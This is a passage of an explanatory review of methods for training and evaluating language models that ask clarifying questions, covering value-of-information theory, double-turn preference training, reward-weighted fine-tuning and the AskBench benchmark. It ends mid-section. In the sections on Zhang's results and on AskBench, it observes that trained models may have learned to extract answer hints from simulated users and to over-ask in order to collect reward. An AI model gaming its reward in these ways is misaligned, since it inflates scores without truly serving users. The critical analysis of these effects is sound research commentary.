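# Training language models to ask clarifying questions, and evaluating them when no answer is the right one

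## Vague requests and what a clarifying question is worth

People rarely tell a language model everything they want from it. Someone might type, "Write a toast for my sister's wedding." The model can write the toast at once and guess at the tone, the length and what the couple are like, or it can first ask a question, such as whether the toast should be formal or funny. A clarifying question is one the model asks the user, before or while doing a task, to learn what the user wants. A direct answer carries out the request without asking anything.

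Several recipes for training a model to ask clarifying questions have appeared since 2024, but researchers disagree about how to tell good questions from poor ones. Some score a question by whether the model then gives the correct answer, which works when there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer fixed in advance. Others look at how much unstated information the question brings out, how well the response suits the person, or how the whole conversation goes. Still others care most about questions that help people find out what they want. The choice among these measures matters most for open-ended requests, such as writing a wedding toast, because they have no correct answer to check against.

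### Readings, details and unformed wishes

The toast request is underspecified because it leaves out information that would change what a good response is. Requests can be underspecified for quite different reasons, and a method that works for one kind of gap can be useless for another.

Sometimes a request is vague because its words have more than one reading. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, give the example of a query containing "football", which means different games in different countries. GPT-4 and Gemini, leading models at the time, each answered for only one game. Someone can usually list the possible readings of such a request and the right answer under each. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 1,172 ambiguous questions for which annotators had done this, with an average of 3.7 answers per question.

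Other requests are clearly worded but leave out details. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, without saying what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The user could not specify every such detail beforehand, because a complete description of an image would have to be as detailed as its pixels. So the assistant must choose which missing details to ask about, and the right choice depends on what the picture is for. If it is for an advertisement in a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food.

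Some users have not made up their minds. The person giving the toast may not know yet whether it should be funny. Such a user has an unformed intent, meaning a wish that is not yet definite enough to state. Asked "formal or funny?", they will say "not sure" or pick one on the spot. Research on decision aids has long faced this difficulty. Boutilier (2002) noted in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that people find it very hard to assess their own utility functions, that is, to put numbers on how good each outcome would be for them. Questions may still help an undecided user, though not by drawing out an answer the user already has.

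Early work on clarifying questions did not always distinguish these cases. In *ConvAI3*, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) set up a public competition on such questions and defined an ambiguous question as one with more than one possible answer. One user in their data asked "What is Fickle Creek Farm" and, when asked whether they wanted its location, replied that they wanted to know where to buy its products. The request left out a detail, but its wording was not ambiguous. The definition also doesn't work for wedding toasts. Many good toasts are possible however much the speaker has specified, so the number of possible answers cannot show whether a request needs clarifying.

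### Why trained models tend to answer at once

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further to respond to requests. Three methods for this further training recur in research on clarifying questions.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with the responses they want, and adjust its parameters to make those responses more probable. They include clarifying questions among the responses to teach the model to ask them. The model learns to ask by imitation, so its questions will be about as good as the ones it imitates.

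Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In an older and still common method, developers train a separate model on many such pairs to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a baseline to keep the trained model from changing too much.

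Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses, so it doesn't need example responses to copy. Each response gets a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses with higher rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt may be a whole conversation. Training then makes the attempts with rewards above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. For example, if four conversations about the same toast get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, so only the last becomes more probable. If all four got the same reward, the model would learn nothing from them.

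Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to guess rather than ask because of the way developers collect preferences. Annotators see only the conversation so far and rank several options for the model's next turn. A direct answer looks complete at that point, whereas a clarifying question looks like an answer with the main part missing, because its benefit comes in a later turn that annotators never see.

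Majority votes further disadvantage clarifying questions. Suppose three annotators judge responses to a question about football, and two of them have American football in mind. An answer about American football satisfies those two and wins the vote, although it fails the third. Asking which game the user means would have served all three one turn later, but that response loses because the two in the majority see no reason to wait.

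Zhang and colleagues speculate that single-turn ranking gave GPT-4 and Gemini their habits. They found that small open models asked more useful questions after training on labels that took the following turn into account, which fits this explanation but does not prove it for GPT-4 or Gemini. The habit persists in newer models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that newer models built to reason at length asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

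Reinforcement learning does not solve the problem by itself. If the developer scores only the model's first response to the toast request, a question gets no reward, because it contains no toast to score. The developer has to let the conversation continue and then give the question some credit for what follows. To decide how much, the developer needs a definition of what a question is worth.

### The value of information

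Decision theory has a standard one. The value of information is how much better the expected result is after hearing the answer to a question than without it. M R and colleagues write it for an assistant like this:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question the assistant might ask, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is a response the assistant could give, and *U(y)* is how good that response would be for this user. The right-hand term is the expected value of the assistant's best response if it responds now. The left-hand term is the expected value of the best response to each answer the user might give, averaged over those answers and weighted by their probability. The question's value is the difference between the two terms.

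In the toast example, the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to want a formal toast or a funny one. Suppose a toast in the right tone is worth 1 and one in the wrong tone is worth 0.2, since the user can salvage a few lines. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, whichever tone the assistant picks. If it asks first, it will write the toast in the right tone and get 1, so the question is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

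That figure leaves out the user's time and patience. Without a penalty for these, the formula would always permit another question, because an assistant that reasons correctly can ignore an answer it has no use for, so hearing one never lowers the expected result. Suppose the penalty is 0.1. The tone question is still well worth asking at even odds. But if the assistant is already 90% sure that the user wants something formal, guessing yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the question adds only 0.08, less than the penalty. Asking anyway would be over-asking, which means asking when the request was already clear enough or when the answer would not change the result.

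The calculation also assumes that the user knows which tone they want. If the user is only partly decided, the tone they name might be the one they will be happy with only four times in five. The assistant's best policy is still to follow the answer, but the expected utility is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The question is worth 0.16 less, even though its wording hasn't changed. If the user has no preference yet, it is unclear what *U(y)* measures.

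### From calendar software to language models

The formula is much older than language models. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer for the definition of information value as an increase in expected utility. The article also gives another measure, the most a person should be willing to pay for the information.

Software designers took up this way of thinking in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for programs in which both the user and the software can take the lead. One is to take account of uncertainty about the user's goals. Another is to use dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties, while considering how much a needless question would bother the user. The paper's example is LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. LookOut estimated from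 an incoming message the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz gave each of the three options two utilities, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they do not. The program weights these by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In an invented example, making an appointment has a utility of 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they do not. Staying quiet is worth 1 if the user wants nothing and 0.2 if they want help. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases, slightly less than choosing correctly without asking. LookOut should then stay quiet when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.8, and act on its own when it is above 0.8. These thresholds change with the circumstances. If the user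 is so absorbed in something else that asking is worth only 0.5, LookOut should never ask, because either staying quiet or acting has a higher expected utility at every probability.

Horvitz's scheme required designers or users to supply the value of asking as a number, which Boutilier instead derived. His system has a set of possible decisions and a probability distribution over what the user's utility function might be. An answer changes that distribution and may change which decision looks best. He defines the expected value of information as the average improvement in the decision, and gives each question a penalty for the mental effort, time and computation it takes. A question is worth asking if its value exceeds its penalty. The system can therefore leave much about a person's preferences unknown, since many of those facts don't affect the decision at hand.

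Boutilier also found that an assistant that evaluates questions one at a time can miss those that are useful only together. For example, the toast might be built around an old family prank. This version is worth 1 if the bride finds the story funny and her parents have forgiven it, and 0 otherwise. A plain toast is worth 0.6 regardless. Each condition holds with probability one half, independently of the other. Learning that one condition holds raises the prank toast's expected value to only 0.5, so the plain toast is still the better choice. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing, and an assistant that looks only one question ahead will ask neither. Asking both is worth 0.1, because one time in four the assistant learns that it can safely write the prank toast and gains 0.4.

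Boutilier's remedy was to treat the whole series of questions as one partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of someone who must act step by step without seeing the true state. The hidden state here is the user's utility function. He assumes that this function never changes, so questions can only reveal it. That is reasonable for users who know what they want and haven't said so, but it fits badly with users who work out what they want while answering. Solving a POMDP exactly is also impractical when questions and answers are free text. In 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to simulate the user's possible answers, but their method still looks only one step ahead, which they list as a limitation.

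Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the idea to questions in ordinary language. Their data came from StackExchange, a network of websites where people post technical problems and others reply, often with a question first. They consider a question good if its likely answer is useful. In their example, someone needs help configuring a computer that runs the operating system Ubuntu. A helper could usefully ask which version of Ubuntu the person has, but the make of their wifi card would probably be of no use. Asking whether they run one exact version on one exact kind of processor would be too specific, because the helper would learn little from a "no".

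Their system scores a question by going through the answers it might receive, multiplying the probability of each by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, and summing. Unlike the formula above, this subtracts nothing for the post as it stands. For ranking that makes no difference, because the same amount would come off every candidate. It does mean that the score can pick the best question without showing whether to ask one at all. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also define the value of a question without a subtraction, but they then compare it with the value of acting at once, which comes to the same thing as subtracting.)

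To train the system, Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts, each with a question somebody had asked about it and the reply. For every post they gathered ten candidate questions, the original one and nine from similar posts. A neural network learned to rate the original question and its answer as useful and the other nine as useless. In practice, a question counted as useful if somebody had asked it about that post, whether or not the poster ever got the computer working.

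Because this was a rough stand-in, ten technical experts judged 500 posts, with two experts per post. At least one expert had called the system's top-ranked question the best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a comparable network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for random choice. When the original question was removed from the candidates, the differences among the neural networks were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the decision theory itself improved the ranking is weak. The two experts for a post agreed on the single best question only slightly more often than chance would produce (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet one expert's favourite was nearly always acceptable to the other, which suggests that several questions may be good ones even when the problem is a malfunctioning computer.

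Two years later, the competition run by Aliannejadi and colleagues measured usefulness more directly. The organisers added a question and its answer to the user's original request, reran the search, and scored the question by how much the results improved. This score is the question's value of information, with utility defined as the quality of the search results.

Recent work applies the same framework to language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or outperformed rules with hand-tuned confidence thresholds, and its advantage was largest when questions demanded a lot of effort. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) applies the idea to models that carry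 out long tasks, where the drawbacks of a question include interruption and delay, and its value should depend on when the model asks it.

### Uncertainty removed and value gained

Another way to choose a question is by how much uncertainty its answer will remove, usually measured in bits. This is easy to confuse with the method above, which considers how the answer will affect the response. An answer that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities yields one bit, and one that settles a choice among four equally likely ones yields two. If one of two possibilities was already more likely, the answer yields less than one bit. The expected reduction in uncertainty is called the question's information gain, a measure that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace to a 1956 article by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

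In the toast example, if the wedding is equally likely to be in a garden or a hotel, the answer to "Where is it?" yields one bit, as much as the answer to "formal or funny?" did. But if the assistant would write the same toast for either place, the best response is the same before and after the answer, so the two terms of the formula are equal and the question is worth 0. With four equally likely venues, the answer would yield two bits, but the question would still be worth 0 if the toast were the same for all of them.

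The tone question can be worth a lot or a little with the same information gain. If the user would be nearly as pleased with the wrong tone, so that a mismatch is worth 0.9 instead of 0.2, guessing already yields 0.95.

| Question | Bits | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, even odds, mismatch worth 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tone, even odds, mismatch worth 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Tone, 90% sure of formal, mismatch worth 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
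| Venue, even odds, same toast either way | 1 | 0 |

The value of a question is therefore different from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Information gain depends only on the probabilities, while value also depends on what the assistant would do with each answer and how much the user would care, so an assistant that pursues information gain will ask about the hotel.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of the same assistant, one that chose its questions by value of information and one that chose them by information gain. Both took the burden of asking into account. The assistants handled ambiguous factual queries from a simulated user, a language model that answered their questions using information they could not see. The two versions answered the queries about equally well. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the information-gain version and a related one that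 asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold needed between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information version.

It is not very surprising that the answers were about equally good. In a factual query of this sort, knowing which reading the user has in mind nearly determines the answer, so most of the uncertainty is worth removing and the penalty is extra questions. A request for a toast or a picture leaves open far more details that don't matter to anyone. An assistant writing a toast could use all its questions on the venue and the food.

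## Scoring a question by whether the right answer follows

Someone who asks about a date wants the right date. On the most straightforward view, a clarifying question is good if it gets this person a right answer that they would otherwise have missed. Nothing else about the question matters on this view, including whether it is clumsy, obvious or considerate.

This view has much in its favor because it scores a question by the answer that follows, which is what the person came for. It is also easy to apply, since a program can compare two short strings millions of times without anyone reading them, and researchers already have large collections of questions with known answers. Asking annotators whether a question looks helpful is slower and probably less reliable. Correctness is also hard to fake. A model trained on a judge's approval may learn to ask questions that merely sound attentive,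 but sounding attentive won't make a wrong date match the expected one.

The view also fits the decision theory. If a correct answer has a utility of 1 and an incorrect one 0, the value of a question is how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. This measure doesn't apply to a request for a wedding toast, which has no single correct answer, but many requests do have one.

### Several users behind one query

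Zhang and colleagues turned this view into a training method. They started from NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, each with answers from up to five annotators. Annotators sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The method treats each answer as belonging to a separate user, who typed the same words as the others but expected something else. Training then goes through these steps for each query:

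1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions. In one version of the method it also writes a direct answer.
2. A simulated user reads the query, one of the questions and the answer that one particular user expects, and writes the reply that this user would give. It does this again for every other user.
3. A second model reads the query, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
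4. A program checks whether each final answer exactly matches the one that user expected.
5. The share of users who got their answer becomes the question's score, and the higher-scoring response in a pair becomes the preferred one. A direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that all users receive the same answer. If it ties with a question, the direct answer wins.

For *k* users, where $y_i$ is the answer user *i* expects and $\hat{y}_i$ is the one they receive, the score of a question *q* is

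$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

EM (exact match) is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting labels double-turn preferences because they depend on the model's second turn as well as its first.

In one example from the test data, a query about when the queen became queen of England comes with three users who expect different dates: 20 June 1837 for Victoria, 6 February 1952 for Elizabeth II and 1 May 1707 for Anne. The trained model responded with a question about which queen the user meant. After the three replies, it gave the expected dates for Victoria and Elizabeth but gave 8 March 1702 for Anne, so its clarifying question scores 2/3.

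We can add two invented candidates. One is a direct answer, 6 February 1952, which satisfies only the user who meant Elizabeth. The other is a bad question: "Do you want the date of the coronation or the accession?" All three users say the accession. Their answer doesn't identify which queen they mean, so the model gives all three Elizabeth's date.

| Response | Victoria | Elizabeth II | Anne | Score |
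|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which queen?" | right | right | wrong | 2/3 |
| 6 February 1952 | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| "Coronation or accession?" | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |

"Which queen?" ranks first. The direct answer and the bad question tie, so the direct answer ranks second and the bad question third, which gives three preference pairs. An annotator who saw only the first turn might well have found the bad question reasonable, but here it ranks below a guess.

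The example also contains a mistake in its ground truth. Anne came to the English throne on 8 March 1702 and became queen of Great Britain when England and Scotland united on 1 May 1707. The model gave the better answer, but exact match marked it wrong. Even for dates, errors in the ground truth make this kind of scoring less reliable.

Using the fraction 1/*k* also assumes that every user has the same weight. Most people who ask about "the queen" presumably don't mean Anne. If 90% mean Elizabeth and 5% mean each of the others, the direct answer satisfies 90% of people and "Which queen?" satisfies 95%, so the question adds 5 percentage points, whereas with equal weights it adds 33. Equal weighting therefore overstates the value of asking when one reading is much more common than the rest.

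DPO then trains the model on the pairs. For each pair it pushes up the quantity

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_p \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_p \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_r \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_r \mid h)}\right)$$

Here *h* is the prompt, $r_p$ the preferred response and $r_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those under the frozen copy, so each fraction measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how close the model stays to the copy. The expression doesn't include the scores, so it treats a pair scored 1 and 0 the same as a pair scored 2/3 and 1/3.

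### What the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4 so that it would ask questions at all. They then used about 65,000 further queries for preference training. Each query had six candidate questions, making nearly 390,000 to score, so it matters that the check takes little compute.

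The test was AmbigQA, whose 1,960 questions include 788 with one answer each besides the 1,172 ambiguous ones. The measure was F1, which compares the set of answers a system gives with the set that users expect and falls both for wrong answers and for missing ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the results over all the questions were:

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
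| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO, ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then DPO, likelihood of the expected answer | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Then DPO, answer matching | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

A single direct answer is at a disadvantage here because, when four users expect four different answers, it can be right for only one of them, for an F1 of 40. The researchers therefore also let the direct-answer model guess as many times as there were expected answers, but this made almost no difference (24.7 with Llama 3). The test was stricter for the systems that asked clarifying questions, since each final answer had to be right for the user who had given the reply.

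The third row is the best evidence for judging questions by their results. The ordinary reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, had been trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single turns. It scored questions by how they looked when asked, and the rest of the training was the same. Llama 3 trained this way did slightly worse than Llama 3 with no preference training. The other two models improved, but by less than they did with answer matching.

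The fourth row scores questions by likelihood instead of exact match. It sums the probabilities the model assigns to each user's expected answer given that user's reply, much as the training method STaR-GATE does for open-ended requests, so it can give partial credit. With Llama 3, the two scoring methods performed almost equally well, but with Llama 2, likelihood did worse than even the ordinary reward model.

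Asking with answer matching also raised Llama 3's F1 on the 788 unambiguous questions from 31.2 to 42.9, a gain nearly as large as on the ambiguous ones (19.2 to 31.7). This gain is harder to explain, because each unambiguous question has only one answer and should need no clarification. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general.

The paper's own examples suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that the simulated user's replies gave away part of the answer. One query asks when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out. The model asked whether the user meant the film released in 2013 or the one released in 2022, and the simulated user chose 2013. The model then gave the right date, 7 August 2013, where the direct-answer model had said March 2010. A real person asking when a film came out might not have known the year. Another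 query asks who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014. The model asked which individual or organisation had won it, which in effect repeated the query, and the simulated user replied that it meant "the individuals who won". The plural hinted that there was more than one winner, and the model named both, while the direct answer had named one.

The simulated user could give such hints because it saw the expected answer before it replied. The researchers threw out replies that contained the whole answer, but this filter would miss "2013", which is only part of a date. Training could even have encouraged the model to seek hints, since a question that elicits one scores well. The figures don't rule this out. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, answer matching raised Llama 3's F1 by 5.3 points on the unambiguous questions and by 5.2 on the ambiguous ones. If the training had mainly taught the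 model to distinguish between readings, the gain should be much larger on the ambiguous questions. The model may still have learned to ask better questions, but these results don't show how much of the gain would remain with users who don't know the answer.

Half of the 8,000 starting questions dealt with ambiguities that human annotators had found, and the other half with disagreements among Llama 2's repeated answers to the same query. After the full training, Llama 2 scored higher if it had started from the questions about its own disagreements (28.3) than from those about ambiguities found by annotators (25.9), and highest with both. The choice made less difference for the other two models. The questions a model needs to ask seem to depend partly on its own uncertainty, which a person can't see by reading the query.

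In the main results, one model asked the question and another gave the final answer. Merging the two into a single model, by averaging their weight changes, reduced accuracy somewhat. With Llama 3, F1 fell from 36.5 to 34.6.

### Letting the model choose

The models in the table that ask questions do so every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could either ask or answer. For these, the direct answer was compared with the six questions, and the rule about ties applied.

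With Llama 3, the resulting model asked clarifying questions about 57% of the queries and reached an F1 of 29.1, better than never asking (24.8) but much worse than always asking (36.5). With Llama 2, the model answered 44% of queries directly and reached 24.3. Selecting the same share at random gave 23.4, and using a separate model trained to recognise ambiguous queries gave 23.9. Training the model to choose therefore gained a modest 0.9 points over random selection.

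The choices did have some logic to them. The separate model was better at telling ambiguous queries from clear ones (59.0% correct against 53.7%, with 52.1% for the random choice), but its F1 was slightly lower. Double-turn preferences reward a model for asking when the reply will let it answer correctly, not for noticing ambiguity. If the model knows nothing about any of the queens, asking which one the user means won't help it answer, however ambiguous the query.

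But in training, every clarifying question for such a query scores 0, and so does the direct answer. The direct answer wins the tie, so the model learns to prefer a confident wrong date to a question. Admitting ignorance would be better than either, but it was not among the options, and the paper leaves it to future work.

The tie rule is also the only penalty for asking in the training, and it is minimal. A clarifying question beats a direct answer if it gets just one more user in a hundred to the right answer, even though all hundred have to reply to it. By F1 alone, the best policy is to always ask. Even on the unambiguous questions, the Llama 3 model that always asked scored 42.9, against 35.2 for the one that could choose whether to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the average number of turns alongside F1, but they don't specify how large a gain in F1 justifies an extra turn,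 and later work on whether to ask has had to look for a way to decide this.

### Using the whole reward

Turning scores into pairs loses information, because DPO uses only which response won. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that information. They first posted the work in June 2025 as *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, and the results help explain why the new title doesn't mention clarification.

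The method is simple. A model holds a number of simulated conversations, each conversation gets a reward, and the model then trains on its own turns in all of them, with each conversation counting in proportion to its reward. Formally, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,\tau)\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, \tau_{t-1})\Big]$$

where *x* is the task, τ the conversation, *r* its reward, $a_t$ the model's turn at step *t* and $\tau_{t-1}$ everything before it. Without the *r*, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the expression is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the reward the model can expect. The bound is tight only while the model still behaves like the one that held the conversations, so the guarantee weakens as training goes on.

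Three conversations about the same task might earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. STaR-GATE fine-tunes on only the best conversation, so it would train on only the first. Reward weighting trains on all three and weights each by its reward. A second version first subtracts the average reward for the task and divides by the standard deviation, so the weights become 1, 0 and −1. The model then learns to repeat the first conversation and avoid the third. Both versions spread the reward evenly over a conversation, so a pointless question gets as much credit as a useful one if the conversation ends well.

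The same framework can penalize questions. If the model can ask as many as it likes, the reward for the final answer shrinks by a fixed factor with every step. With a factor of 0.9, an answer worth 1 at the start is worth 0.81 two steps later, so a question has to improve the answer enough to make up for the delay. The experiments used conversations of fixed length, so they did not test this.

The researchers ran the method on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice science questions. The reward came from a model judge, meaning a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. The judge, GPT-4o, had the correct option and gave an overall mark out of ten for accuracy, reasoning, explanation and similar criteria, so the reward did not strictly measure correctness.

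Most of the experiments contain no clarifying questions. In these, a scripted teacher tells the model to think again and then asks for its final answer, and the version with standardised rewards had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. In the two experiments where the model did ask questions, accuracy after training was between 24% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The untrained model scored 10% and 6%, probably because it often failed to state an answer in the required form, and training may have fixed little besides that. The training was meant to increase the judge's overall mark, but in both experiments the trained model's mark was lower than the untrained model's. The standard errors imply only about 50 test conversations in each experiment.

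Reasoning was more useful than asking on these tasks, as Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy compared with the other experiments, but the tasks left very little to ask about. The model played a student who had to ask a teacher one question about one of the four options. The science question was already complete, so asking could not recover any missing information. Reward weighting may still be a good way to train models to clarify, but these experiments don't show that it is.

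### Taking information away on purpose

Complete questions leave nothing to clarify, so *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) builds a benchmark, AskBench, by making existing exam questions incomplete. The questions cover mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removes or blurs some of the information in each question and lists what it took out. Each item on the list is a hidden detail that the model under test can recover by asking. The list serves as a rubric, a set of criteria that a judge can check one at a time.

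In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, gives his electrocardiogram (ECG) findings, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The altered version says only that a patient has chest pain and asks what the ECG shows. The rubric lists the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG pattern. The correct diagnosis is unchanged, so the final answer can be checked as before.

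A second set of questions keeps all the information but adds a false claim. In one question, the user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating the release of insulin, and asks why it then rarely causes low blood sugar. In fact, metformin mainly reduces the liver's output of glucose. For this set, the rubric lists the claims the model has to correct before it answers. Each set has 400 questions.

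In the test, a model has up to three turns and must answer on the last one. A judge model decides whether each message is a question or a final answer, plays the user by revealing only what the tested model asks for, and grades the final answer.

Zhao and colleagues used the same arrangement to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by GRPO. Before the last turn, the model gets these rewards:

- −2 for giving a final answer
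- −0.8 for a question that touches nothing on the rubric
- 0.8 for a question that covers some of the rubric
- 1 for a question that covers all of it

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and yet another question −2.

Answer matching gives a question credit only through the final answer. Here the model gets credit for a question when it asks it, which makes learning easier when a conversation has several turns. But the credit depends on the rubric. If the model asks whether a patient with chest pain smokes, it loses 0.8 because the exam question never mentioned smoking and so the rubric doesn't include it, even though a doctor might well want to know. The model also earns the most by covering the whole rubric in one message, which favours a questionnaire over a conversation.

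The table gives the main results as percentages. "Covered" is the share of conversations in which the model recovered every hidden detail, or corrected every false claim, before answering.

| Model | Details missing: correct | Covered | False claims: correct | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 84.0 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 11.8 | 73.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2 | 21.4 | 44.3 | 18.8 |
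| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on missing details | 61.5 | 67.9 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on false claims | 61.7 | 80.7 | 54.8 | 89.4 |

After training, a small model overtook two of the leading models of 2025 on questions with missing details. Part of this gain came from answering better rather than asking better questions, because training also made the model much more accurate on exam questions with nothing missing. On complete medical questions, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6% when it trained on questions with missing details, and to 99.2%, above Gemini's 94.3%, when it trained on questions with false claims. That improvement would lead to more correct diagnoses whether or not the model asked anything.

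The comparison is cleaner in mathematics. Training on problems with missing details barely changed accuracy on complete problems (76% before, 78% after), but raised accuracy on incomplete ones from 42.2% to 73.0% and coverage from 34.0% to 83.0%. Most of that gain must therefore come from asking questions. This is the strongest result in this line of work because the problems had real gaps, the answers could be checked, and the model's underlying ability hardly changed.

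Gemini got 56.7% of the answers right but recovered all the hidden details only 12.4% of the time, so in at least 44% of cases it answered correctly without every detail the rubric listed as necessary. Some of the exam questions are multiple-choice, which makes guessing easier. Some of the details probably didn't matter much. When Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of their questions, they found cases where the missing information was not strictly decisive. A detail that doesn't affect the answer has no value of information, but the reward still encourages the model to ask for it.

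Higher coverage can also accompany lower accuracy. The model trained on false claims corrected all of them 89.4% of the time, far more often than the one trained on missing details, but still got fewer answers right. Zhao and colleagues' figures for false claims therefore don't support their statement that accuracy gains consistently follow gains in coverage. On these questions, both trained models also remained well behind Gemini, which had no special training.

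The researchers added a stricter two-turn test in which the model's first message must be only a question. Gemini's accuracy on false claims fell to 1% because it answered straight away in 387 of 400 cases. The model trained on false claims scored 26%. The test mostly measures whether a model follows the question-only rule. A reply that corrects someone's wrong idea about metformin and answers their question in the same message would serve them well, but it would fail the test. Zhao and colleagues do describe it as a stress test, not a model of normal conversation.

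Supervised fine-tuning on conversations from the same process taught the model to ask, but its accuracy when details were missing reached only 42.5%, and its score on HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, fell from 52.6 to 24.7. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 60.6. Copying good clarifying conversations seems to have damaged the model's other abilities in a way that learning from rewards did not.

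The main side effect of the reward was over-asking. After training on false claims, the model asked at least one needless question in 46.3% of conversations about them, up from 0.8%. The reward's definition may be part of the cause, because it counts the rubric items that the latest question mentions, whether or not the conversation has already dealt with them. Asking about the same items again can therefore earn another 0.8, while answering a turn early loses 2.

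The same habit appeared on IN3, a collection of vague and clear tasks. The untrained model answered all of the clear tasks without asking anything, while the two trained versions did so for 62.5% and 50% of them. The sample was probably tiny, since every reported rate for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth. Still, a drop is to be expected, because every training query had something missing or false in it, so the training included no cases where the model should answer at once.

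## What scoring by correct answers takes for granted

Zhang and colleagues score a clarifying question by the share of simulated users who then receive the answer they expect. The method needs known correct answers at the end, when a program checks the result, and at three earlier points. Applying the same steps to the request "write a poem for my sister" shows what goes wrong when there is no correct answer.

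### Four uses of the answer

The method first turns a list of answers into a list of users. This makes sense for the queens, because someone who expects Victoria's date and someone who expects Elizabeth's want different things. But it can also count people who want the same thing as different users. NQ-Open lists the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier once in kilograms and once in pounds, so the method counts two users. The problem is much worse with poems. Five people would write five different poems for the sister, and the method would count five users, though any one person might be happy with all five poems.

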